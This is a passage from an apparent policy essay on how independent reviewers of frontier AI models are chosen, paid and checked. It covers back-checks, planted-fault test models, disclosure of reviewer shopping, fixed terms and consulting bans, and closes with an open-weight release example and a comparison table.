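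Developers would object that every new reviewer has to learn how the company works, and that more outsiders would see its secrets. Assigning one reviewer to a company for two years would reduce both problems, but a developer that happened to draw a lenient reviewer would then keep that reviewer for ten models. Back-checks would matter more under two-year assignments, and there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one of the ten reviews was back-checked.

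### Can a back-check detect leniency?

Two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an AI model is safe, so a back-check that contradicts the first review does not prove that the first reviewer was dishonest. Khan notes that there is no agreed method for evaluating some of the most serious dangers, including loss of control over a model.

Judging reviewers by how often a back-check disagrees with them can make a lenient reviewer look more reliable than an honest one. Suppose one model in ten ought to fail, and honest reviewers err on 20 percent of models, independently of each other. Two honest reviewers will then disagree on 32 percent of models. A reviewer that passes everything will disagree with an honest back-checker on only 26 percent, because it never wrongly refuses a safe model.

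Counting only the cases in which the reviewer passed a model and the back-checker refused it makes it easier to tell a lenient reviewer from an honest one. This would happen in 16 percent of an honest reviewer's back-checks and 26 percent of the lenient reviewer's. But a good chance of telling them apart would still require more than 90 back-checks of one reviewer, and each reviewer would have about two a year.

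Random assignment allows a quicker test of whether a reviewer is lenient. No reviewer should receive unusually safe models, so officials can compare how often they reject models. With these error rates, an honest reviewer would pass ten models in a row only about 5 percent of the time. When developers choose their reviewers, the same record is much weaker evidence of leniency, because the reviewer's clients might be careful developers. Even under random assignment, a reviewer could hide its leniency by occasionally rejecting a model from an unimportant developer.

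Models with a planted fault are a better test, because whoever planted the fault knows the right answer. An honest reviewer would wrongly pass two such models in a row only 4 percent of the time, while the lenient reviewer would pass both. Two or three well-disguised test models could therefore reveal more about a reviewer than decades of ordinary back-checks. But they work only for faults that researchers know how to create, and a reviewer that recognised a test could be strict only on that test.

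Ordinary back-checks would still catch a reviewer that skipped its tests or invented the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and recommend specifying questions and pass criteria before testing starts. If a reviewer reports that a model failed 95 percent of dangerous biology tasks, a back-checker can run the same tasks on the same model. Repeating the tasks does not show whether 95 percent is safe enough, and the reviewer should not be free to decide that after seeing the result. Because back-checks are poor at exposing generous judgements, they are more useful when more of the verdict rests on measurements and fixed criteria.

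### Disclosure, fixed terms and bans on side business

If developers keep the right to choose their reviewer, the law could still require them to disclose every reviewer they approach. With the error rates above, a model that passes its only review has about a 3 percent chance of being dangerous. If the public learns that two other reviewers refused it, the chance is about 31 percent.

The case for this rule comes mainly from Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, because the FDA withdrew its similar proposal for ethics boards before it could produce evidence. Reviewers should also have to report approaches, including informal ones, so that officials could compare the two lists and find omissions.

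The rule would still miss a developer that approached only the most lenient reviewer. Langenbucher recommends that reviewers publish general information about their testing methods and standards, along with short certificates or scores for individual clients. This would help outsiders judge a certificate, but it would also help developers find the easiest test. Disclosure would take little effort and produce the first good data on how much developers shop for lenient reviewers, but it can't replace assigning reviewers to developers.

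Fixed terms would protect a reviewer after its appointment. The developer would hire it for, say, three years and could not dismiss it or renew the contract. The reviewer would therefore lose no later fees from that client by writing a harsh report in the first year. To protect developers, a regulator could end a contract for proven misconduct, such as leaking secrets or doing no work.

The evidence for fixed terms alone is weak. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not make their reports reliable. A reviewer near the end of its term may also be lenient because potential clients will see how it treats the current one. With only six developers in the market, this is a serious weakness unless someone other than the developers appoints reviewers.

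Banning reviewers from selling other services to the developers they review removes a less visible form of payment. According to Langenbucher, critics think reputation is an especially unreliable safeguard when a reviewer also earns consulting fees from its client. A developer can withdraw consulting work without appearing to interfere in the review. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep review strictly separate from consulting.

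They would also limit how much an auditor depends on one client. In other industries, the usual warning threshold is 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's annual fees from a single client. A firm that reviewed only the six frontier developers could not stay below either threshold, because even if it worked for all six equally, each would supply 17 percent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on clients outside the frontier. A central pool avoids the problem because no developer is a client in the ordinary sense.

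The main objection to strict bans is that experts are scarce, and many have worked for AI developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit. They suggest that recent employees of AI companies could work on narrow technical parts of an audit under someone else's direction. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided the lead auditor can understand and challenge what these employees report.

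### One open-weight release

Suppose a developer has offered a model on its own servers for six months and now wants to publish the weights on 1 March. Once the weights are public, any safeguard that depends on correcting mistakes later loses most of its value.

An IVO could lose its licence for a bad assessment, but revocation would not remove copies of the weights already released. Insurance would help a little more, because Weil would require the insurer to reassess a developer that moves to open weights. The developer might wait if the premium were high. But after publication, the insurer could no longer demand better monitoring or a fix. Weil expects policies to last one year, while the weights could cause harm many years later. The law could require the developer to buy several years of coverage before the release, but some catastrophes would still be too large to insure.

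A government reviewer would be more effective if the developer needed its permission to release a model. Under OpenAI's plan, the company could release the weights on 1 March even if CAISI had not finished its review. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as Hashim and colleagues report, so an unfinished review would delay publication. Delay is the right default because nobody can reverse the release of weights.

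The July FRONTIER text relies instead on emergency orders. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. That might be enough time for a second review if the order came before 1 March. Anyone who violated an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

A back-check of one review in four would also usually come too late or not at all. A second reviewer should examine every open-weight model before publication, and both reviewers should have to approve it. If each reviewer misjudges 20 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent, the second review cuts the chance of approving a dangerous model from 20 to 4 percent. It would also delay more safe models, because at least one of the two reviewers would wrongly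 refuse 36 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for a single reviewer.

If one model in ten is dangerous, the second review prevents 16 dangerous releases per 1,000 models and wrongly delays another 144 safe ones, so it is worth having if a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as delaying a safe model. That is almost certainly true of weights that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it may not be true of a model that the developer can withdraw within hours. Reviewers with similar methods would share some mistakes, so the administrator should prefer a second reviewer that tests the model in a different way.

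Both reviewers should test versions of the model that they have tried to make more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Some weeks before releasing the weights, the developer should have to publish the reviewers' verdicts and the names of any other reviewers it approached.

The table shows what each design would do to the developer's three powers if lawmakers adopted it alone.

| Design | Choosing the reviewer | Paying the reviewer | Hiding the verdict |
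|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVOs, as in the July FRONTIER text | Developer chooses from a licensed list | Developer pays | Mostly prevented, because reports also go to the government |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer chooses its insurer | Developer pays, but the insurer bears part of the cost of mistakes | Possible unless insurers must disclose their assessments |
| Government reviewer | Removed | Removed | Prevented from government, but not necessarily from the public |
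| Official reviewer funded by a levy | Removed | No individual leverage, though the industry may bargain over the levy | Prevented from government, but not necessarily from the public |
| Random assignment from a central pool | Removed, unless developers can create conflicts | No individual leverage, though the industry may bargain over the levy | Possible unless reports go directly to a regulator |
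| Disclosure of every reviewer approached | Developer chooses | Developer pays | Much harder, if the rule covers informal approaches and verdicts |
| Fixed terms without dismissal | Developer chooses at the start of each term | Developer pays, but cannot threaten to stop during the term | Unchanged |
| Ban on side business | Developer chooses | Removes consulting income but not the review fee | Unchanged |
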